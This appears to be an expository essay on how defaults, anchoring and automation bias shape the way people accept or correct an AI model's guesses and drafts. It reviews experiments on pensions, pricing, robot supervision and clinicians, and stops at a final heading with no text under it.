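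These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly keeping the default indicated that an employee wanted it. Suppose 1% of new employees wanted that combination, and all of them kept it. To match the observed total, about 61% of the others must have kept it too. Someone who wanted the default was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to keep it as someone who didn't, so knowing that an employee kept it raises the probability that they wanted it from 1% to 1.6%. The true share may have been higher, because before 1998 employees who did nothing were not enrolled, and some of them might have been happy with 3%. But even if the share was 10%, only about one in six of the employees who kept the default wanted it.

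The default also lowered some people's savings. In the later group, 65% were saving 3%, compared with about 53% if automatic enrolment had only brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Roughly one new employee in eight was therefore saving 3% but would have picked another rate if they had enrolled on their own. Before the change, most participants picked 6% or more. The average rate among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4% of pay.

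According to Madrian and Shea, employees kept the default partly out of inertia and partly because they took it as investment advice. Among those earning under $20,000 a year, 74% kept the full default, compared with only 30% of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. Better-paid employees had more money at stake, which may have made changing the default worth the effort. They may also have known more about investing and needed less advice.

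### Requiring a choice

When people choose differently under two defaults, a condition with no default helps show whether one or both influenced them. White and colleagues describe an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, published in 2003, that asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. Of the participants, 82% chose to be donors when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose without a default, and 42% when the default was not to donate.

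So a default that matched the majority's active choice changed almost nothing, while the opposite default cut donation by 37 percentage points. Of the 58% who remained non-donors under the second default, at most about a third would have refused if someone had made them choose. How strongly accepting a default indicates what a person wants therefore depends partly on how good the guess was.

An active choice is also an imperfect measure of preference. Carroll and colleagues point out in a 2009 paper that requiring employees to make their own pension decisions forces them to struggle with a time-consuming question they may not be qualified to answer. An assistant that asks people what they want before acting also requires them to choose, and the same limits apply.

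### Whether the effect fades with time

White and colleagues argue that defaults work mainly on people in a hurry. In their first experiment, 122 people decided whether to give a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. Overall the default made no difference, with 50% donating when donation was the default and 48% when it was not. But a donation default increased giving among people who decided in under 1.6 seconds and reduced it among those who took longer than 3.9 seconds.

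People who choose quickly may differ from people who choose slowly, so in the next two experiments the researchers set the time limit. With two seconds to choose, 73% donated under a donation default and 31% under the opposite default. With unlimited time, the shares were 50% and 57%, so the default's advantage disappeared. When the experiment was repeated, the shares were 86% and 32% with two seconds, and 74% and 57% with unlimited time. The 17-point gap with unlimited time fell just short of statistical significance, but it is not trivial. White and colleagues pooled these experiments with a fourth and several pilots, and concluded that the default advantage is trivial or absent when people have longer to choose.

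"Longer" means about six seconds on average, with ten cents at stake. Dinner and colleagues' participants took 43 seconds on average and still showed a default effect of 23 points, and Madrian and Shea's employees had months to decide. A two-second limit probably produces a different kind of default effect, in which people run out of time to consider or select the alternative. The experiments are good evidence about people glancing at a notification, but weak evidence about someone who has all week to change a booking.

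Pension defaults lose much of their effect on savings over the years. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, compared about 118,000 employees hired just before or just after nine companies introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, suggests that these policies raise saving by 2.6% of income, but Choi and colleagues' full estimate is 0.6%.

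Only part of that gap comes from people changing what the company had set. Many employees leave before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdraw 42% of their balances in cash. The gap also narrows because people in the comparison group, who were not automatically enrolled, gradually join and raise their contributions on their own. Choukhmane likewise finds that the gains are smaller after 36 months than after 12, so people who seem passive under one default may just be slow to act.

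Many employees actively refused the automatic increases, even though these were the default. In a sample of 21 companies, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and the share had fallen to 29% by the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted employees before any increase took effect, and people who accept a default before feeling its consequences may not keep accepting it. Clients of the investment company Vanguard accepted more often, at around 60%, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample.

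### Editing a prefilled car

Joining a pension plan is a single decision with a few settings, whereas an assistant's draft is more like a product configurator that starts with a complete car and lets the buyer change features such as the engine, paint and gearstick. *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010) reports three field experiments with people configuring cars and made-to-measure suits, in which only the order of the features varied.

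The conference version, *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2008), describes how some customers chose features in order from the most options to the fewest, while others went in the opposite order. Customers could revise any decision, so the order should not affect which product someone with settled preferences ends up with. The researchers nonetheless predicted that customers who began with the longest lists would accept more defaults later on, even for easy choices with few options. They reasoned that comparing many options is tiring and that people put too much effort into the decision in front of them, as though it were the last.

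The order in which people saw the features affected how often they accepted the default, which changed the design of the suits and both the design and price of the cars people bought. Two buyers with the same preferences could therefore leave different features untouched if they saw them in a different order. A reward learner that gave every untouched feature equal weight would infer that the two buyers had different tastes.

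The same problem would arise when a traveller checks an itinerary. If they spend ten minutes comparing thirty hotels before they reach the preselected seat, leaving it in place is weaker evidence that they want it than if the seat had been at the top of the page.

### What this implies for an assistant's guess

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. The safest inference is that people leave more of an assistant's wrong guesses in place when the guesses are harder to change.

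How the assistant presents its guess probably matters too. A seat it has already booked is more likely to become the reference point than one it only proposes. Saying it chose the window "based on your last twelve flights" should strengthen the endorsement, at least for users who trust it. Travel and shopping are also consumer decisions, the kind for which Jachimowicz and colleagues found the largest default effects, though nobody has established why.

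Firm preferences should weaken the effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether anyone told them about the nudge. If this holds for assistants, a label such as "I chose this for you" may help users notice a guess without making them less likely to accept it. Getting them to think about the alternative first might help more, as it did with the light bulbs. Telling them that people differ might also help more. In three studies, Desiraju found that a default with this information was better than a standard default or a forced choice at helping consumers with different preferences choose the option that suited them.

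When an assistant repeats a guess, people get more chances to object, especially if the guess has a noticeable downside each time. A traveller may accept a preselected window seat on three cramped flights and change it on the fourth. The assistant should then reconsider what the first three acceptances meant, rather than conclude that the traveller's taste has suddenly changed.

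## How a guess pulls the correction towards itself

A traveller who would pay $200 might raise an assistant's guessed price limit from $150 to only $180. This correction is better evidence of what the traveller wants than silence, because it shows that they noticed the guess and rejected it. But the guess still influenced the new figure. Psychologists call this kind of shortfall anchoring and have studied it for half a century, mostly with questions of fact.

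In the founding experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, about 36% of the arbitrary 55-point difference between the starting numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

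If the two groups would have given the same estimate without the wheel, that 36% is the anchor weight, w. The weight varies by question. In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman tested 15 quantities and found that, on average, about half of the difference between a high and a low starting number remained in people's estimates.

### Why people stop adjusting too soon

Anchors can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result by far too little.

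*The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) suggests that people correct too little because they stop once they reach a plausible value, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons and colleagues, 2010) describes a loop in which people test an estimate, keep it if it seems good enough and otherwise move further from the anchor. Most people find a wide range of values plausible, so they tend to settle on the side nearer the anchor. For example, an American estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 212°F, the figure at sea level, and work down. If anything from 150 to 190 seems possible, they may stop at 190.

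Adjustment to the edge of a plausible range can't explain every case, because it requires people to start outside that range, and Strack and Mussweiler (1997) point out that plausible anchors also pull judgments. The rival account, selective accessibility, covers these cases. As *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* describes it, people test whether the true value could equal the anchor, and the test brings to mind information that fits. A traveller who considers whether $150 would be enough may remember pleasant cheap rooms they have stayed in, and those memories are still fresh when they choose their own figure. Query theory, which Dinner and colleagues used to explain the light-bulb choices, describes a similar process.

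Which process is at work matters because trying harder should help someone who stopped adjusting too soon, but may not help someone who recalls only things that fit the anchor. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) argued that people adjust from starting points they come up with themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain ones that others provide. Simmons and colleagues found instead that people do adjust from anchors others provide, and that wanting to be accurate makes them adjust further when they know which way to go. They consider the two accounts complementary. The traveller didn't choose the assistant's price limit, but usually knows at once whether it is too low or too high, so some extra thought should bring the correction closer to what they want.

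Stopping early may also be reasonable. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) suggest that people trade accuracy against time. Each further adjustment takes about as much effort as the last but removes less error. Suppose the right limit is $100, the guess is $60, and each step of thought closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The fourth step reduces the error by about $4.10, and a fifth would reduce it by only about $3.30. If the traveller would accept up to $3.50 of extra error to avoid a step, they should stop after four, at about $84. In two experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that people adjusted less when taking time was penalised more heavily and more when errors were, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or been given it.

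The evidence for these accounts is less secure than the evidence for anchoring itself. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's work. One found evidence against the claim that warning people about the bias changes how far they adjust. The other found robust anchoring but, according to its title, no effect from either a warning or a distracting memory task. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move steadily in one direction from an anchor.

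Another possibility is that large changes feel excessive. In one study in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants adjusted less after considering whether an outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor. If so, the design of the price control could affect the correction. When the traveller raises a limit from $150 to $200, a slider that runs from $100 to $200 moves to its far end, while one that runs from $50 to $1,000 barely moves.

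### From facts to prices

People who don't know a fact have good reason to look for clues, even bad ones. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that people are often also unsure what something is worth to them, though they should find that easier to judge than an unfamiliar fact.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Either answer could determine whether they actually bought it. The 20% of students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest would pay $16. Yet the vast majority of all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball,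 and the better wine above the ordinary one.

The students might not have known what a keyboard was worth, so the next experiment used something they could judge directly. The researchers played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream. They then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Over the next nine trials, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of various lengths. The averages were 39.8 cents after the low price, 59.6 cents after the high one and 43.9 cents after none. The gap between the low-price and high-price groups was 19.8 cents, about half the 40-cent difference between the anchors, and it did not shrink over the nine trials.

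The anchor seems to have changed how much payment people asked for, but not how much they disliked the sound. In a version that used longer sounds and took the anchor from social security digits, people with low digits asked for $3.55 on average to hear the sound, and people with high digits asked for $5.76. Yet both groups later ranked the sound about the same among other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. So when a traveller corrects an amount, their order of preference may be more reliable than the amount.

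The first anchor also had a lasting influence. In another experiment, 44 people heard three different unpleasant sounds and considered a payment before pricing each one. Half considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half considered the same payments in reverse. For the third sound, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45.3 cents, even though it had just considered 90. The group that started at 90 cents asked for 63.1. An assistant's poor first guess may therefore still influence a person's answers after the assistant offers a better guess.

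### What the replications found

Later experiments on valuations have mostly found smaller effects, and sometimes none. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) used an anchor that nobody could mistake for information. Each of 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the price they named by an estimated 1.9 cents (95% interval −10 to 14 cents), so w was probably no more than about 0.14.

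Ioannidis and colleagues then compared their result with other experiments that paid people according to their answers, including those by Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) and Maniadis and colleagues (2014). They also included *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* by Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), who wanted to know why anchoring replicated well in classic estimation tasks but inconsistently when people said what they would pay. The table shows some of the results. A ratio of 1 means the anchor had no effect.

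| Experiment | What people valued | How the anchor could appear to them | Average value after a high anchor, divided by average after a low one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Annoying sounds | Informative | 2.16 |
| Ariely and colleagues | Ordinary products | Possibly informative | 1.71 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Ordinary products | Possibly informative | 1.30 |
| Maniadis and colleagues | An unfamiliar good | Informative | 1.29 |
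| Ioannidis and colleagues | Wine | Plainly random | 1.05 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Ordinary products, when selling | Plainly random | 1.00 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | An unfamiliar good | Plainly random | 0.96 |

Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that anchors move valuations when people think the anchor is informative. In a 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson, about a third of participants said they had thought social security digits were informative, although the digits look irrelevant. Yoon and colleagues told participants that a price was random but didn't explain where it came from, so participants could still have suspected that it was informative.

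The obviously random anchors in this comparison came from only two research teams, so the evidence for the conclusion is limited. The conclusion also fits poorly with the wheel of fortune experiment, where an equally random number still moved people's estimates about the United Nations. People may hold their own valuations more firmly than their guesses about facts, or the wheel's effect may be weaker than its fame suggests.

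Broader reviews support a middle position. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results, covering most of the classic kinds of anchoring, and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after correcting for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number. In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. The effect was larger when the anchor was not random and in experiments outside the laboratory. The first review found weaker anchoring when people had financial incentives, but the second found no discernible difference.

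An assistant's guess isn't random, users see it outside the laboratory, and they have good reason to think it informative. It therefore seems likely to anchor the amounts they type, even though the most dramatic early results on anchoring look exaggerated. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the valuation experiments are consistent with any w from about zero to a half, and none of them let people edit a draft.

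### When a system's prediction moves a person's rating

Recommender systems come closer to the assistant's situation, because the anchor is a guess about what this particular person will like. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how such predictions affect people's stated preferences. In the first two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them in full. The predictions still pulled their ratings towards them, even though people had little need of a system's opinion about whether they had enjoyed what they had just seen.

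*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* found that the pull was continuous and linear over a range of distortions. Distorting the prediction by two stars therefore moves the rating about twice as much as distorting it by one. A constant anchor weight would produce this pattern.

A viewer who gives four stars instead of three may have enjoyed the programme more, or may be using the scale differently, as the people who priced the scream seem to have done with dollars. If only the use of the scale changed, spending should stay the same. But *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which recommendations influenced consumers' economic behaviour as well as their ratings. A rating given minutes later can't show whether a guess can lastingly change what someone wants.

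Either way, a recommender estimates θ from these ratings. If it predicts four stars and the viewer gives four, the match is some evidence that the prediction was good, but weaker evidence than if the viewer had rated the programme without seeing the prediction.

### A formula for partial corrections

The anchor weight gives a simple model of a correction. If g is the guess, θ the value the person really wants and y the value they put in its place, then

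y = (1 − w)θ + w·g.

Suppose a traveller's true limit is $100 a night and w is 0.4. If the assistant guesses $60, the traveller changes it to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = $84. The assistant searches with the new limit and shows the results. The traveller, now starting from $84, raises the limit to $93.60. If the assistant had guessed $140, the same traveller would have lowered it to $116 and then to $106.40.

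If corrections continued for ever, both sequences would reach $100. But a traveller who tolerates an error of $10 stops at $93.60 in one case and at $106.40 in the other. The same preference produces two limits almost $13 apart, and a learner that treats the final figure as accurate will infer two different values of θ.

A better guess doesn't always lead to a better result, either. From $80, the traveller would go to $92 and stop, because the error is then only $8. That leaves them further from $100 than if the assistant had guessed $60, because the worse guess would have prompted a second correction. They wouldn't correct a guess of $91 at all, which would leave them further off still.

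The formula is only an approximation, and explanations of anchoring differ on when it should hold. If people decide in advance how many steps of thought to give a question, the same share of the gap remains whatever its size, so w is constant. If they stop at the first acceptable value, the remaining error has a fixed size. A traveller who would accept anything from $90 to $110 would correct guesses of $60 and $20 alike to $90, so w would be 0.25 for the first guess and 0.125 for the second.

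Some results don't fit the formula. People who heard no price for the scream asked for 43.9 cents on average, and those who heard the 50-cent anchor asked for 59.6 cents. A weighted average of 43.9 and 50 can't be higher than 50. Perhaps the second group took 50 cents as an opening offer and held out for more. The formula also overstates the effect of unrealistic anchors. Chapman and Johnson found in 1994 that raising an already unrealistic anchor had less effect than raising a realistic one by the same amount.

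An assistant could estimate w by varying its guesses at random, then use w to work back from $84 to $100. But it would be unwise to treat that estimate as a fixed trait of the user. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) used more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that measures of how easily a person is swayed are unreliable.

### When moving towards the guess makes sense

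So far θ has been a figure the traveller knows and fails to type. But a price limit depends partly on what decent rooms cost in that city, and the assistant may know this better than the traveller. In that case, the traveller can be sensibly learning from the guess by moving towards it.

Suppose the traveller thinks $100 is about right, but could easily be wrong by $20 (a standard deviation). The assistant's guess of $60 has a typical error of about $24.50, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the traveller's. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve, the best way to combine the two figures gives the guess a weight of

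20² / (20² + 24.5²) ≈ 0.4.

The traveller should then settle on $84, the same figure that anchoring produced. In this case, $84 improves on the traveller's original figure, with a typical error of about $15.50 instead of $20.

How much someone should learn from a guess depends on what it was based on. If the assistant guesses a traveller's price limit from tonight's room prices, the traveller can learn something about the city. A limit based on their past bookings mostly repeats what they already know, and a guess about whether they enjoy sitting by the window should hardly change their mind.

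Some of the experimental results are hard to explain as learning. The television viewers had already watched the programme. The people who priced three unpleasant sounds had all seen the same three figures, so anyone who treated the figures as information should have settled on the same price regardless of their order. But a single correction of a price limit to $84 is equally consistent with anchoring and with learning. If the traveller was anchored, the assistant should aim for $100, but if they learned from the guess, raising the limit back to $100 would ignore what they had learned.

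## How often people miss errors in a machine's output

A partial correction shows that someone noticed an error. To measure how often people miss errors entirely, researchers need outputs whose errors they already know. They usually plant the errors themselves and count how many people catch them, which gives a direct estimate of the correction rate, c.

Asking people whether they check a machine's output is a poor way to find out how often they miss errors, because someone can check an answer and still miss what is wrong with it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Most knew that generative AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example against other online sources.

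### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People may rely on a machine's output instead of checking it, even when contrary evidence is in plain view. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who suggest this happens because automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have.

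Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a distrust of automated decisions. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms did better than humans overall.

Automation bias leads people to correct fewer of a machine's errors, while algorithm aversion leads them to correct more but also to change output that was right. A high correction rate therefore doesn't prove that people checked carefully, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. An assistant needs to know how often people accept wrong output and how often they accept right output to judge how strongly an acceptance suggests that the output was right.

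### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people online to check ten greenhouse gas figures each against tables in company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, and they modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight conditions:

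- Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. A participant would have scored 43% by accepting all seven and 57% by rejecting them all. Participants averaged 66% when they only had to mark errors and 68% when they also had to supply the right value.

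People who had to supply a value rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors, which the paper's abstract stresses, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy rose slightly, so the additional correct figures they left alone must have outnumbered the additional errors they missed. A regression that adjusted for age, sex and other differences found no effect on accuracy. The choice model that reward learners use also predicts that the extra work of supplying a value discourages both justified and mistaken objections.

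The type of error mattered much more. The table adds a likelihood ratio for each type, assuming that people accept 90% of correct figures.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of people who caught it | Likelihood ratio in favour of a right figure after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented digits | 82% | 5.0 |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | 3.9 |
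| A figure that broke the task's rules | 31% | 1.3 |

The bottom of every screen showed the rules for a valid figure. For example, it had to cover the whole company and be a total in tonnes, not a percentage. More than two-thirds of participants still accepted a figure that broke the rules, so an acceptance gave almost no evidence that the figure followed them.

Even more people, 79%, rejected a figure that was correct. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know the difference between market-based and location-based measures of emissions from purchased electricity. On questions this technical, a person's acceptance might even be evidence that a figure is wrong, because 69% of people accepted the wrong figure and only 21% accepted the correct one. Those two figures came from different tables, so this comparison is an illustration rather than a measured likelihood ratio.

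No one in the experiment read the tables without a suggested figure, so the results can't show how many of the misses came from automation bias and how many from the difficulty of the task. People who didn't understand the rules might have chosen the same wrong figure on their own.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying their best, or that £0.75 was too little and the top 10% too hard to reach. Seeing three wrong figures at the start, rather than three right ones, didn't make people more careful either. This is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, although ten figures may be too few for trust to grow or fade.

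A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference, but the difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

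If the same holds for assistants, a learner that uses one correction rate for everyone will give too much weight to an enthusiast's acceptances and will count some of a sceptic's objections as evidence of unusual preferences.

Timing how long someone looks at a suggestion may not help much in telling whether they judged it correctly. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and their average time was the same whether they judged a figure correctly or not. In the regression, slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more right figures.

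### Supervising a good robot and a bad one

People can often see a robot's mistakes as they happen, without the reading needed to check a table. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 placements and could push the arm to a different place at any time. The robot planned to place 75% of the shapes correctly for half of the people and 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied how clearly the arm's path showed where it was heading.

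The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that a better success rate would earn them more money. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the maximum payment.

Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's planned failures, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's. People also changed 9.8% of the competent robot's good placements, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its failures, and to interfere needlessly with the incompetent one, which is the opposite of what they found.

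Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds, so they step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The timing of the corrections fits this account. When the arm's path made its goal clear early, people corrected the competent robot with an average of 16% of the path left, and the incompetent one with only 4% left. With ordinary, efficient paths, the figures were 14% and 5%. They acknowledge that this analysis treats every correction as independent, although each person made many, so it may overstate how certain the difference is.

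However, the result for missed failures is doubtful because two of the paper's rates conflict. With the incompetent robot, each person saw about 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. Someone who missed 11.3% of the failures would have left about five of them alone, along with at most 16 successes. Failures would therefore be at least a quarter of the placements they left alone, but the paper reports 4.1%.

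The conflict disappears if two labels were swapped. Someone who missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's 48 failures would have left about two failures and nearly 16 successes alone, so about 11% of the untouched placements would be failures, which matches the paper's other figure. The swap also reconciles the competent robot's figures and better fits the total number of corrections. On this reading, people missed more of the competent robot's failures (7.1%) than the incompetent robot's (4.1%), as Wang and colleagues had originally expected. The difference fades quickly, and without the first eight placements it is too small to distinguish from chance.

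The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about when a learner should put more trust in silence. With the figures as printed, people were about 32 times as likely to leave a good placement alone as a bad one when supervising the competent robot, and about 9 times as likely with the incompetent one. If the labels are swapped, the ratios are about 13 for the competent robot and 24 for the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues advise learners to be more cautious about treating silence as approval when a robot is highly competent, which fits the swapped figures better.

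When most of a machine's output is wrong, it isn't safe to assume that whatever people leave uncorrected is right, even if the likelihood ratio is high. On the swapped figures, 11.3% of the placements people left alone with the incompetent robot were failures, compared with 2.8% for the competent one. The incompetent robot had the better likelihood ratio, but three quarters of the placements it planned were failures.

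Whichever reading is right, people missed far fewer errors than they did in the emissions tables. They could see the colours of the shape and the hole, had one placement to watch at a time, and needed no special knowledge to tell that a red square didn't belong in a blue hole. The unneeded corrections and their timing don't depend on the doubtful labels. They suggest that people held the better robot to a stricter standard, which is evidence against the assumption that people's readiness to correct depends only on the size of the error.

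### Corrections that make things worse

A person who notices a problem may still fail to improve the situation, as the operators in *Q-OIL* often did. The researchers judged the operators' actions with a program they had trained to do the same tasks. It estimated how many more steps the robot would need to reach its goal after each action.

By this measure, an operator's action during a correction left the robot needing about 3.2 times as many steps as the best action would have. When people demonstrated a task instead of correcting the robot, the figure was 1.9. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the operator stepped in. Operators may do worse in corrections because they take over when the robot is already in an awkward position. The controls probably also hurt their performance, since they steered a simulated arm with a desktop device while watching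 two camera views.

In *Q-OIL*, stalled progress distinguished the moments just before an operator intervened. The robot's individual actions were about as good then as at other times. People may therefore never correct a single poor move that doesn't hold the robot up. A rule based on stalled progress identified 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5% of the moments the progress rule flagged were real interventions, so most of what prompts people to step in remains unexplained.

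Some corrections that looked like mistakes may have been another way of doing the task. For example, the robot could grasp an object from the left or the right, and an operator who couldn't see which approach it had learned might steer it towards the other. The researchers think these different approaches explain why the trained robots preferred actions unlike those of the people who had corrected them. A robot trained to treat every correction as right would then learn two incompatible methods.

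### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Professionals still follow wrong advice, even though they have the knowledge that most people checking emissions figures lacked. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

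The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, right diagnoses were about 29 percentage points less common in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, which was optional, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

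The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap may come from the lack of good advice rather than from following bad advice. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. They were less accurate when the AI was wrong than they had been without it.

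*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram had a suggested grade that appeared to come from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to make the system seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

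These numbers give a rough estimate of how strongly a radiologist's agreement indicates that a suggestion is right. If every wrong grade repeated the suggestion, the least experienced radiologists accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, about 80% of the time. Their likelihood ratio, the rate of accepting right suggestions divided by the rate of accepting wrong ones, would be 1, so their agreement would be no evidence that the suggestion was right. For the most experienced, the ratio would be 1.5. The true ratios are higher if some radiologists rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong grade.

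Experience helped, but highly experienced radiologists still got more than half of these images wrong. The suggestions were wrong 12 times in 40, so the experiment overstates the risk in everyday practice if a real system errs less often. Every radiologist began with ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether that early success made them more trusting. Beck and colleagues found no such effect after three correct suggestions.

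People don't always defer this much. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of heart traces in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. The gap between that and four-fifths probably reflects differences in the task, the people and how often the machine erred, so no single correction rate describes professionals either.

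### Editing notes and letters

A draft is harder to check than a suggested diagnosis because it contains dozens of statements, and the reviewer isn't told which one is wrong. Review still helps a great deal, but it misses some errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

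The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A doctor can compare a wrong dose in the draft with what they remember, but if the draft leaves out an allergy, nothing in it prompts them to check.

Doctors may miss more errors in AI-written notes than they realise. *One note in three* (2026) counts the errors made by three AI scribes, which turn consultations into written notes. It cites a vendor's study in which doctors, working unaided, and an automated reviewer checked the same notes. The doctors found errors in 6.2% of the notes and the automated reviewer in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was right, the doctors found no errors in about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But it may also have flagged details that a doctor would reasonably let through, and the vendor had an interest in the result.

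Even so, people often edit the output. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 41% said they correct nearly all their notes, while 16% correct a tenth or fewer. Yet 44% said they find errors in only 10–30% of notes. Different doctors may have given these answers, but the mismatch suggests that many edits do something other than fix errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients, and that nearly every draft needed editing before they could send it. The drafts were usually longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, so some of this editing may have been trimming.

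A system that learns only from the edited text can't distinguish a sentence that a doctor removed because it was false from one removed because it was wordy. Even a heavily edited draft may still contain errors, since a doctor can polish every paragraph without noticing that the patient's allergy is missing.

### Which errors survive checking

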